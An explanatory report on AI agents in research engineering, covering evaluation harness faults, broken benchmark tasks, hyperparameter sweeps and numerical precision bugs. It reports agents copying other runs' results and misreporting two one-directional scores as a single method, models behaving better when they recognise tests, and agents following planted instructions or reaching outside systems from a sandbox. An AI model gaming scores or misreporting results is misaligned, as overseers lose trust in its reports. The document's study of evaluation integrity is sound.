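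Later checks also found errors in the agents' favour. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the agents' logs that found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks having both. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which Matplotlib assigns colours. Earlier agents had rarely exposed such flaws because they got stuck installing software. The benchmark was still saturated after the team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, with the best agent scoring 100% and several others 97.4%.

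The agent program still made a large difference. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex, at the same reasoning setting. The rise from 20% therefore reflects better programs as well as better models. In repeated runs, agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't help in deciding which results to check.

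Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long, and the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. The five people were co-authors of the study, which measured time rather than correctness.

Papers are often harder to rerun than the ones in CORE-Bench. The benchmark left out code that takes more than 45 minutes to run, which excludes most training of large models. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also criticises it for drawing on a site whose projects are already likely to be reproducible. Even when a rerun succeeds, it repeats any mistakes in the original code. If a paper's script skipped 120 crashed rollouts and reported 60%, an agent that reran it perfectly would also get 60%.

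## Evaluation harnesses

An evaluation harness produces the scores that an analysis script reads, so any error in the scores carries over into the plot. Coding agents write harnesses quickly because the parts are standard and public code has many examples, but checking whether the scores are right takes much longer.

### The parts of a harness

| Part | What it does | A typical fault | Effect on the score |
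|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset loader | Reads the questions and the right answers | A limit of 50 questions, left over from a quick trial | The score covers only the first 50 |
| Prompt template | Puts each question into the model's format | It omits the markers between the user's turn and the model's | The model continues the question instead of answering it, and scores lower |
| Sampling settings | Control randomness and the length of answers | The length limit cuts off long answers | Right answers count as wrong, mostly on hard questions |
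| Tools and sandbox | Let the model run code in an isolated environment | A software package is missing | Correct programs crash and count as failures |
| Answer extraction | Finds the final answer in the model's text | It recognises "B" but not "(B)" | Models lose points for formatting |
| Scorer | Compares the answer with the right one, using a rule, a set of tests or a judge model | The judge mistakes politeness for agreement | The agreement rate rises |
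| Aggregation | Combines the scores into a total | It leaves out attempts that crashed | The score usually rises |

A misconfigured sandbox can also do harm outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity runs where models with live internet access had reached real organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

Evaluation code can have a large effect on a model's score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a well-known case involving MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with one group's evaluation code and 48.8% with another's, although the weights were identical. The two programs used different prompt templates and extracted the answers differently.

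A fault matters most when it affects one model more than another. Suppose the flattery harness tells each model to begin with "Yes" or "No", and the extraction code reads only the first word. The original model follows the instruction and agrees with 48 of the 400 false statements, or 12%. After training, one model agrees with 160, but 120 of those responses open with praise, such as "Great point!", so the code finds no answer in them.

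| Treatment of the 120 unreadable answers | Calculation | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as disagreement | 40/400 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 40/280 | 14% |
| Read them correctly | 160/400 | 40% |

The training changed the model's style, and the new style hid the effect the researcher was looking for. Both faulty results are within sampling error of 12%, so she would conclude that the training had made almost no difference.

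A broken evaluation harness will very often pass if the only check is that it runs to the end and prints a plausible number. Nobody knows in advance how often a newly trained model will agree with false statements, so 10% looks as believable as 40%. A sorting function is easier to check because the agent can test it on a list whose correct order it knows.

### How public harnesses treat failed attempts

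Established harnesses have similar weaknesses. Masters and colleagues examined 50 public repositories that compute benchmark scores or training metrics for language models and agents. They fixed one version of each in April 2026 and read the code to see what happened when a model's reply never arrived, a judge's verdict was unreadable or a run stopped early. None of the 50 printed the number of failed or skipped attempts beside the main score. In the worst group, of 11, failures silently altered the score itself. Another 31 dropped failures without a visible count, and nine logged them somewhere less prominent. (One repository appears in two groups.)

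The code for MT-Bench, which uses a judge model to grade chatbots, is in the worst group. When the code can't find a score in the judge's reply, it records −1 and then leaves that answer out of the average. If this happens more often for one model than for another, the ranking could change, and readers couldn't tell from the published scores.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is in the mildest group. By default, an error on a single question fails the whole run, which is annoying but hard to miss. Users can turn this setting off so that a long run continues past errors, but the final accuracy then comes without an error count. An agent told to finish the evaluation has an obvious reason to turn the setting off.

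The audit's figures aren't estimates for all evaluation software, because the team chose the repositories deliberately. Reading the code also shows what can happen to a score, but not how often it happens. The team also has its own remedy to promote, a standard format for publishing the full record of each attempt.

Their second test is stronger evidence because it keeps the models' outputs fixed and changes only the rule that turns them into a score.

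| Benchmark | What changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | The evaluation script or extraction rule | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | The evaluation script or extraction rule | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | A matching rule or a judge model | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | Checking the final database or the list of tool calls | 16.9 |
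| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | Counting above-median results or only gold medals | 20.9 |

The MLE-bench figure won't mislead readers who know whether it counts beating the median or winning gold. The τ-bench result is more worrying because both scoring rules are reasonable measures of whether the agent did the job, yet switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring rules mostly agree on short answers, but long tasks require more decisions about scoring, such as what counts as an attempt and how much credit to give partial work.

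A safety evaluation can also miss forbidden tool calls if its scorer reads only the agent's written replies. Masters and colleagues reanalysed a public dataset from a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. The agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 cases where its written reply was safe.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

A harness can run its tests as intended and still give a wrong score if the tests are wrong. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in public Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. The harness runs hidden tests, many of which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and selected 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified.

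Even that much checking missed many faulty tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for diagrams that show Python type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The original fix for one mathematics task dealt with three bugs, but the agent received a description of only one.

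The audit covered only tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the task never mentioned, recalled from the project's release notes. When a task omits a necessary detail like this, having seen the answer in training can matter more than programming skill.

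OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, using agents for much of the checking. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and look through the surrounding code, which helped them tell vague requests from ones a careful programmer could work out. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

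| | Agents, with a researcher deciding | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Share of the benchmark with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases, which is useful agreement for such a laborious job. But the agents fell furthest short on tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass without leaving anything unusual in the log.

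Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither measured how many faults the filter had missed among the other 445. Checking a small random sample of those would have given a rough upper limit on the number missed. If engineers had checked 50 and found no faults, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 6%, or about 27 tasks.

If the broken 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks rejected every solution, no model could pass more than 70% of the benchmark. The best models pass 80.3%, so some broken tasks must be passable, either because they accept bad work or because models guess or remember the missing details.

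### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A harness can greatly change the score even when it has no faults. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's leading model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

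| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score was 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. Those scores come from different effort settings, but when the settings match, the model still scored 36 points higher with the second harness at maximum effort and 45 points higher at high effort. It also scored higher with the second harness at the "none" setting than with the first at maximum effort.

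OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how harness settings affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but it uses the changed settings in its own products.

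ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its provider's own features. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities should usually prefer the harness with more features, because a minimal one can understate what users will get out of the model.

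Experts also make simple mistakes. HealthBench Professional tests how well models help doctors and other clinicians. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), gave the model a score of 63.4. On 22 September, OpenAI revised its HealthBench results to correct a misconfiguration, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now gives 64.7. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card's change log what had been misconfigured. The correction is small, but it widened the model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

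An outsider can check part of that result. The scoring rule takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which an answer exceeds 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 = 64.7

The arithmetic is correct, but it would have been correct even if the run had been misconfigured. Finding that fault would have required both the settings and the transcripts.

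### Agents as harness builders

Porting is probably the easiest harness work to give an agent. It means rewriting an existing benchmark to run in a shared framework such as Inspect, which supplies the code for calling models, running sandboxes and keeping logs. The agent has to translate the loader, the prompt and the scorer, and can refer to the original program to see what each should do.

The original harness also makes a strict check possible. An engineer can save its prompts and the model's answers, then confirm that the new version produces the same prompts, character for character, and that its scorer marks every saved answer the same way. The model doesn't run again, so chance can't explain a difference. Comparing total scores isn't enough, because two versions can both report 280 right answers out of 400 and still disagree on 60 questions, 30 in each direction. Outsiders couldn't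 run this check in the MMLU dispute because, as Masters and colleagues point out, neither group had published its prompts and answers.

New evaluations have no existing version to copy. Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom use models to build and run tests of behaviour. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation, an auditor model plays the user and simulates tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, such as flattery, and generates many scenarios that might bring it out. It then runs them and estimates how often and how strongly the behaviour appears.

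When models write the questions, imitate the environment and do the scoring, each job can go wrong without an error message. A scenario may never give the tested model a real chance to misbehave, so a low misbehavior score is weak evidence of good behavior. If the simulation is clumsy, the model may recognize the test and behave better than usual. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its own alignment tests.

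The rate also depends on the test's scenarios. In one of those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions on a planted message board in 52% of samples, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke that behaviour, so the difference between the models is more informative than the 52% rate.

### Checking the judge and the tests

A researcher can check a judge model by labelling a sample of transcripts herself, without seeing its verdicts. Simple agreement can flatter the judge when the behaviour is rare. Suppose she finds flattery in 20 of 200 transcripts. The judge flags 14 of those 20, and also flags 10 of the other 180. It agrees with her on 184 transcripts, or 92%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

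κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researcher flags 10% and the judge flags 12%, so they would agree on 80.4% by chance (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88). Kappa is (0.92 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.59, so their observed agreement of 92% is much less impressive than it looks.

The judge's errors also distort comparisons. It catches 70% of transcripts with flattery and wrongly flags 5.6% of the rest. If new training cuts the true rate of flattery from 10% to 2%, the judge's figure falls only from 12% to 6.8%, so a fivefold improvement looks like less than a twofold one. These error rates may change if the new model writes differently, so the researcher should label transcripts from both models.

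Graders make mistakes even on simpler material. Masters and colleagues had four graders check the same 5,064 BrowseComp answers, and the graders disagreed on 274 (5.4%), although each answer only had to match a known one. Graders have much more room to disagree about whether a long conversation contains flattery.

When the scorer is a set of tests, the usual check is to confirm that the reference solution passes. That would not have caught the `get_annotation` fault, because the reference solution used the name that the tests required. A better check also includes a correct solution that works differently and several that are plausible but wrong. For the flattery harness, a dozen hand-written answers would be enough, including one that opens with "Great point!" and then agrees. The researcher should write them herself before she sees the agent's code. If the agent has misunderstood what counts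 as agreement, its own tests will probably repeat the mistake, and the scorer will pass them.

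## Hyperparameter sweeps and other work with a measured score

Some engineering tasks produce a number that an agent can use to judge its work, such as the loss after training or a program's running time. The most common example is the hyperparameter sweep. Agents can easily write and launch sweeps, but they are worse at choosing which settings to try next. The best score in a sweep also usually overstates how well the winning settings perform, whoever runs the sweep.

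### How a sweep runs

Suppose the researcher in the flattery experiment wants to tune four settings instead of one: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the dataset, and the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The sweep has six stages.

1. Define the search space, which is the range allowed for each setting. If the program draws learning rates evenly between 0.00001 and 0.001, 91% of them will be above 0.0001. Drawing the exponent evenly instead puts half of them on each side.
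2. Launch the runs. A script writes a settings file for each one and starts the training program.
3. Schedule them. Sixty one-hour runs on eight GPUs take eight hours.
4. Monitor them for crashes, stalled jobs and losses that shoot upwards.
5. Stop the weak runs early, to free their GPUs.
6. Choose a winner.

Most sweep code is standard and has many public examples. A typical silent bug is a script that passes an option called `learning_rate` to a training program that expects `lr` and ignores unrecognized options. Every run then trains at the default rate, and the plot wrongly suggests that the learning rate makes no difference. To catch this, the training program can record the settings it used and stop if they differ from those requested.

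### Ways to choose the next run

Trying every combination of five values for each of the four settings would take 625 runs. Random search draws combinations at random. With 60 draws, the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, however many settings there are. But random search doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

Bayesian optimisation does learn from them. It fits a statistical model to the finished runs, which predicts the score of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. A simple rule for choosing the next run is to take the combination with the highest value of

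predicted score + β × uncertainty

Suppose one combination has a predicted score of 70 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 68 with an uncertainty of 3. With β = 2 their values are 72 and 74, so the program tries the second, which has a lower predicted score but might turn out much better.

Successive halving saves time by stopping bad runs early. For example, it could train 16 hyperparameter combinations for half an hour, then continue the best eight to one hour, the best four to two hours and the best two to four hours. That takes 20 GPU-hours, against 64 for training all 16 for four hours. However, it can drop runs that improve slowly at first. A low learning rate often looks worse after half an hour even when it would have given the best result after four.

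Unlike these methods, a coding agent can read the logs, work out why a run failed, and rewrite the training code instead of only changing numbers in it.

### Agents against search algorithms

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether it has improved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

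That is a good result, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary search algorithm would have done as well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods on the same task. Each method got 24 hours of GPU time with each of three seeds, and most could change only 14 settings taken from the training script. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting settings score about 0.991.

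| Search method | Language model used | Average best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | None | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent editing the code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with a language model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

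TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation that favours settings resembling the best ones so far. CMA-ES samples settings from a normal distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards the better results.

The agent that could only choose settings hardly improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. It settled early on a narrow range of settings and made small changes within it. Letting the agent edit the code helped a great deal, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the agent almost equalled TPE. The difference was 0.0002, and results varied by about ten times that much between seeds, so the two are better described as tied, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent fell short.

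The agents in this comparison were also simpler than today's coding agents. They saw a list of past results and proposed the next trial, with no tools for investigating a failure.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) finds the same narrow search when a model chooses launch settings for GPU kernels. The open model gpt-oss-120b and TPE each had 50 trials per kernel, and TPE found the faster version in most cases. For the softmax operation, 83.7% of the model's proposed thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14.4% of TPE's.

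A language model can supply knowledge that a search algorithm would have to discover by trial. In Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search and the model makes the proposal on 30% of trials. In one case, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern that uses a lot of memory. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a pattern that uses less memory. The run set a new best score for that search. When a smaller model made 80% of the proposals, the average score was 0.9902, worse than the 0.9785 that CMA-ES reached alone (lower is better).

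Another way to combine them is to let the agent run the search and use Bayesian optimisation as a tool. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, built such an agent, called Sara, on Claude Opus 4.8. Sara can get suggestions from the optimiser, override them, or narrow the search range partway through.

They first tested Sara on standard mathematical functions, which they disguised because the language models had recognised some of them and gone straight to the answer. Sara did about as well as Ax, an established optimiser. Centaur and another method that relied on a language model's proposals did much worse, at times worse than random sampling. Centaur's success on autoresearch therefore probably depended on its model's knowledge of training language models, which didn't help with the disguised functions.

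When Brunzema and colleagues described a real neural-network tuning problem in words, Sara began with better settings than Ax, but their final results were very close. Prior knowledge seems to reduce the number of early runs needed more than it improves the final result. That still helps when each run takes so much compute that the researcher can do only ten.

The researchers also had to instruct Sara to consider each result before choosing the next run. Without that instruction, it could accept the optimiser's suggestions without question, or write a loop that ran the search without looking at the results. The instruction made these behaviours less common but did not stop them. For tuning numbers in a fixed range, the evidence supports using a standard optimiser, with an agent to set up the search, diagnose failures and propose changes to the code.

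### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores vary randomly between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. If she runs each setting once and picks the highest score, that score will be 71.9% on average. The extra 1.9 points are luck, and the gap grows with the number of settings she tries.

| Equally good settings tried | Average excess of the best score |
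|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

This makes comparisons unfair when one method gets more tuning. If she tries 20 settings of a new safety method and one setting of the old method, the new one will appear 1.9 points better even if the two are identical. Agents make the problem worse because they make it easy to try another hundred settings.

She can reduce the excess by retraining the top settings, say the best three, with four new seeds each and ignoring their original scores. The average of four runs has a standard deviation of half a point, so if she picks the best of the three averages, the excess falls to about 0.4 points. To remove it completely, she can choose the winner first and then report its average over another set of new seeds.

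New seeds don't correct for luck in the choice of questions, however. If she used the same 400 questions to compare every setting, the winning setting may suit those questions particularly well, so the final score should come from questions not used in the sweep.

An agent that keeps every change that beats its best score so far will also collect some lucky ones. Suppose 700 changes all have no effect and only noise separates the runs. The first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of false improvements is

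1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Karpathy's agent found 20 apparent improvements. The gain on a larger model is good evidence that some of them were real, but it doesn't show that all of them were.

A single run of each method can give a misleading comparison. In Ferreira and colleagues' results, where lower scores are better, CMA-ES reached 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst, while TPE averaged 0.9768. One run of each could have put either method ahead.

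### Making code faster

Speed is a convenient score because an agent can time a program within minutes and check that the output is still correct. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

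Anthropic calls this superhuman but warns that the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not represent a speed-up of real training. The human figure also does not show how far an expert would get in a week. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is strong evidence of progress.

OpenAI has a similar test, NanoGPT. The agent gets one H100 GPU and has to train a small language model to a target level in the shortest possible time. The reward is the fraction of the training time that it saves:

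reward = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times faster training. On this scale a 4-times speed-up would score 75% and a 52-times speed-up 98%, so how impressive an improvement looks depends heavily on the scale. The two companies' tests start from different code, so their results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but says the test doesn't show that a model could design and operate a very large training run.

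In KernelGen 1P, another of OpenAI's tests, a model must write fast kernels for the company's own hardware. OpenAI says Astra performs strongly on it. Public code should contain few examples for private hardware, so this result favours the feedback explanation over the training-data one, though OpenAI may have trained the model on its own kernel code.

### Building better models

Improving a model's accuracy gives slower feedback than improving its speed, and there are more ways to do it. MLE-Bench Revised contains 72 machine-learning competition problems, some from 2025 and 2026. An agent can submit up to three solutions and see their scores on the test data. This helps it improve but also allows a little selection error. If three solutions are equally good, the best of their scores will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high.

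*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on seven tasks, such as classifying images and predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. Each agent tried each task five times, for a total of 245 runs, and each run had 40 to 120 minutes on one GPU. The agents had to train their models from scratch in all but one task.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average improvement over the baselines, at 30%, and Qwen 3.6+ the lowest, at 19%. Almost half of Opus 4.7's average came from image classification, where it raised accuracy from the baseline's 34% to 69%. The top four agents averaged between 28% and 30%, too close to rank with confidence.

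Among the seven agents compared, those that launched more training scripts tended to score lower. Qwen launched 36 in one attempt at the molecule task, all with the same basic design. Opus 4.7 usually launched five to eight per task and tried several designs. This doesn't prove that fewer runs are better, because the sample is small and a weaker agent may need more runs. But the pattern fits the evidence from autoresearch that an agent's advantage lies in changing the design, and that it loses much of this advantage when it only tunes hyperparameters.

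Outright failures were rare. In the most common one, the model trained properly but the scoring program couldn't load it, because a speed optimisation had renamed its weights. Running the scoring program on an early checkpoint would have revealed the problem in time to fix it.

On RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research-engineering tasks, whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. In the first comparison, in 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. This is a reason not to use short tests to judge how agents will do on long projects. The agents were still strong on some individual tasks, and one wrote a faster GPU kernel than any of the experts.

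### Long tasks with few attempts

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents longer and more open-ended tasks in *ResearchGym*. They removed the new method from the code of five 2025 conference papers, but kept the data, the older methods and the scoring program. The agent had 12 hours to invent a better method than the older ones.

An agent using GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in only one of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the method from the paper. Scores usually stopped improving after about nine hours.

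The agent could score its own work throughout, so a measured score is not enough to make a task easy. It took 99 minutes on average to make its first attempt at the main part of a task, and it made about eight attempts per run, while the search methods in the autoresearch comparison mostly had 300 or more. The tasks also needed new ideas, but poor execution was probably the bigger problem. Even when the researchers told the agent the central idea of the missing method, its scores fell short of the older methods, though they had only about one such run per task.

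The agents often rushed and managed their time badly. They started compute-heavy runs before checking that the code worked, or left no time for scoring. They also stuck with the first approach that ran. Running experiments in parallel should have saved time but caused more trouble. One agent started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

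Another agent made the opposite mistake and assumed that a crashed run was still training. The training log stopped growing at 12:57 pm. The agent checked the file at least six times over the following hours and noticed that the timestamp had not changed, but decided that the output was probably delayed. It was looking at memory use, which was still rising, instead of checking whether training had advanced. A simple script that raises an alarm when the step count stops increasing would have been more reliable.

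The agents in these tests used GPT-5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may manage time better. Coordinating parallel jobs matters especially for sweeps, which consist mostly of such jobs, but the agent can leave that to a conventional scheduler, which already does it well.

### Cheating on the score

An agent working to improve a score may raise it without doing the task. In *ResearchGym*, a Claude Code agent couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk and copied results from earlier agents' runs. The researchers fixed this by isolating each run.

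Some cases are harder to classify. In the image-segmentation task of *1GC-7RC*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made its model process each image three times, once normally and twice flipped, and average the results. This is a known technique and raised the score legitimately, but it also tripled the computation per image. If the researcher cares about how much computation the model uses, the score has to include it.

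Kampa and colleagues scored the final models with a clean copy of the scoring program kept outside the agent's workspace, so an agent could not have raised its score by editing the scorer. PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI's test of further training for existing models, uses a judge model to look for cheating and gives flagged attempts a score of zero.

Neither precaution helps if the agent reports its own results. Another *ResearchGym* task was to match images to captions in both directions. A Claude Code agent produced one version that scored 79.0% from image to text and 0.1% in reverse, and another that scored 79.3% from text to image and 0.1% in reverse. It then reported the two high scores as if they came from a single method. Requiring one saved model and scoring it in both directions would have exposed the problem.

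## Debugging numerical instability and silent training faults

A sweep compares settings fairly only if every training run does its arithmetic correctly. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round off whatever doesn't fit. This rounding is usually harmless, but it can freeze weights, drive the loss to infinity, or make a model slightly worse with no error message. The strongest coding agents can now find most single bugs when asked to look. They do much worse when several faults overlap, and they often leave bugs in place once the score looks good.

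### How number formats cause faults

Training software mostly uses three number formats: fp32, which takes 32 bits per number, and fp16 and bf16, which take 16. All three store a number in binary scientific notation:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

The exponent bits determine the range, which is how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine the precision, which is how close together neighbouring numbers are.

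| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |

The 16-bit formats halve the memory and run faster on GPUs, but fp16 tends to run out of range and bf16 out of precision.

The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers doubles each time the exponent goes up by one. Between 256 and 512 the gap is 2, so bf16 cannot represent 257. Because 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last significand bit is zero, so 256 + 1 gives 256. If an evaluation harness counted right answers by adding ones in bf16, the count would never get past 256, and a model with 300 right answers out of 400 would score 64% instead of 75%.

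Weights can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a bf16 weight is 1.0 and an update adds 0.001. The next bf16 number above 1.0 is 1.0078, so the sum rounds back to 1.0. Subtracting 0.001 also leaves the weight at 1.0, because the next number below is 0.9961. After a thousand updates of +0.001, an fp32 weight would have reached 2.0, while the bf16 weight would still be 1.0.

bf16 always loses an update smaller than about 1/512 of the weight. Adam, a common refinement of the basic training rule, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at the flattery experiment's lowest learning rate, 0.00001, no weight larger than about 0.005 would move. The trained model would behave almost exactly like the original. The same symptom appeared when the evaluation script failed to find the checkpoints, which a misnamed folder can cause.

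The usual remedy is mixed precision, which does most of the multiplication in 16 bits but applies the updates to a master copy of the weights kept in fp32. Another is stochastic rounding, which would round 1.001 up to 1.0078 about 13% of the time and down to 1.0 otherwise, so the weight is right on average.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. A GPU splits a long sum into many parts, and the order in which it adds them can change from one run to the next. Two runs with the same code, data and seed can therefore drift apart, unless the engineer chooses slower operations that always add in the same order. The same effect contributes to training-inference mismatch in reinforcement learning, where the training and inference programs compute different probabilities from identical weights.

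### Loss spikes, NaNs and slow degradation

In fp16, 300 × 300 is 90,000, which is above the format's limit, so the result becomes infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity, or subtracting it from itself, gives NaN ("not a number"). Softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities, shows how this happens:

probability of i = e^(score i) / Σ e^(score j)

With scores of 12 and 10, e^12 is about 163,000 and overflows, so the probability of the first option is infinity divided by infinity. Good implementations subtract the highest score from every score before exponentiating. The scores become 0 and −2, nothing overflows, and the probability is 0.88. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, and both would pass a test with small scores.

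A calculation that involves a NaN usually returns NaN, so a single NaN can spread to every weight in the model within one step. This is easy to notice if someone is logging the loss.

Numbers can also be too small for fp16, which rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero. Engineers reduce this problem with loss scaling. They multiply the loss by, say, 1,024, which makes all the gradients 1,024 times larger, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update.

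Rounding a small number to zero can cause a loss spike. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size, which it computes from the average of recent squared gradients. If the gradient is steadily 0.0001, its square is 0.00000001, which fp16 stores as zero. The denominator is then only the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, typically 0.00000001. The ratio should be about 1, but it is 0.0001/0.00000001, or 10,000, so the weight moves 10,000 times too far.

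Lost updates are harder to spot because small weights keep learning while large ones stay frozen. The loss still falls, but more slowly, and it levels off too high. Without a good run for comparison, the engineer might blame the dataset or the learning rate, since either can produce a similar curve. A faulty chip can also produce one.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the loss has been falling normally and turns into NaN at step 4,210. An experienced engineer would do roughly the following:

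1. **Reproduce the fault.** She restarts from the checkpoint at step 4,000 with the same batches in the same order. This works only if the checkpoint includes Adam's running averages, the position in the dataset and the state of the random-number generator. A fault that returns at exactly step 4,210 probably comes from the data or the code. One that moves around suggests an order effect or unreliable hardware.
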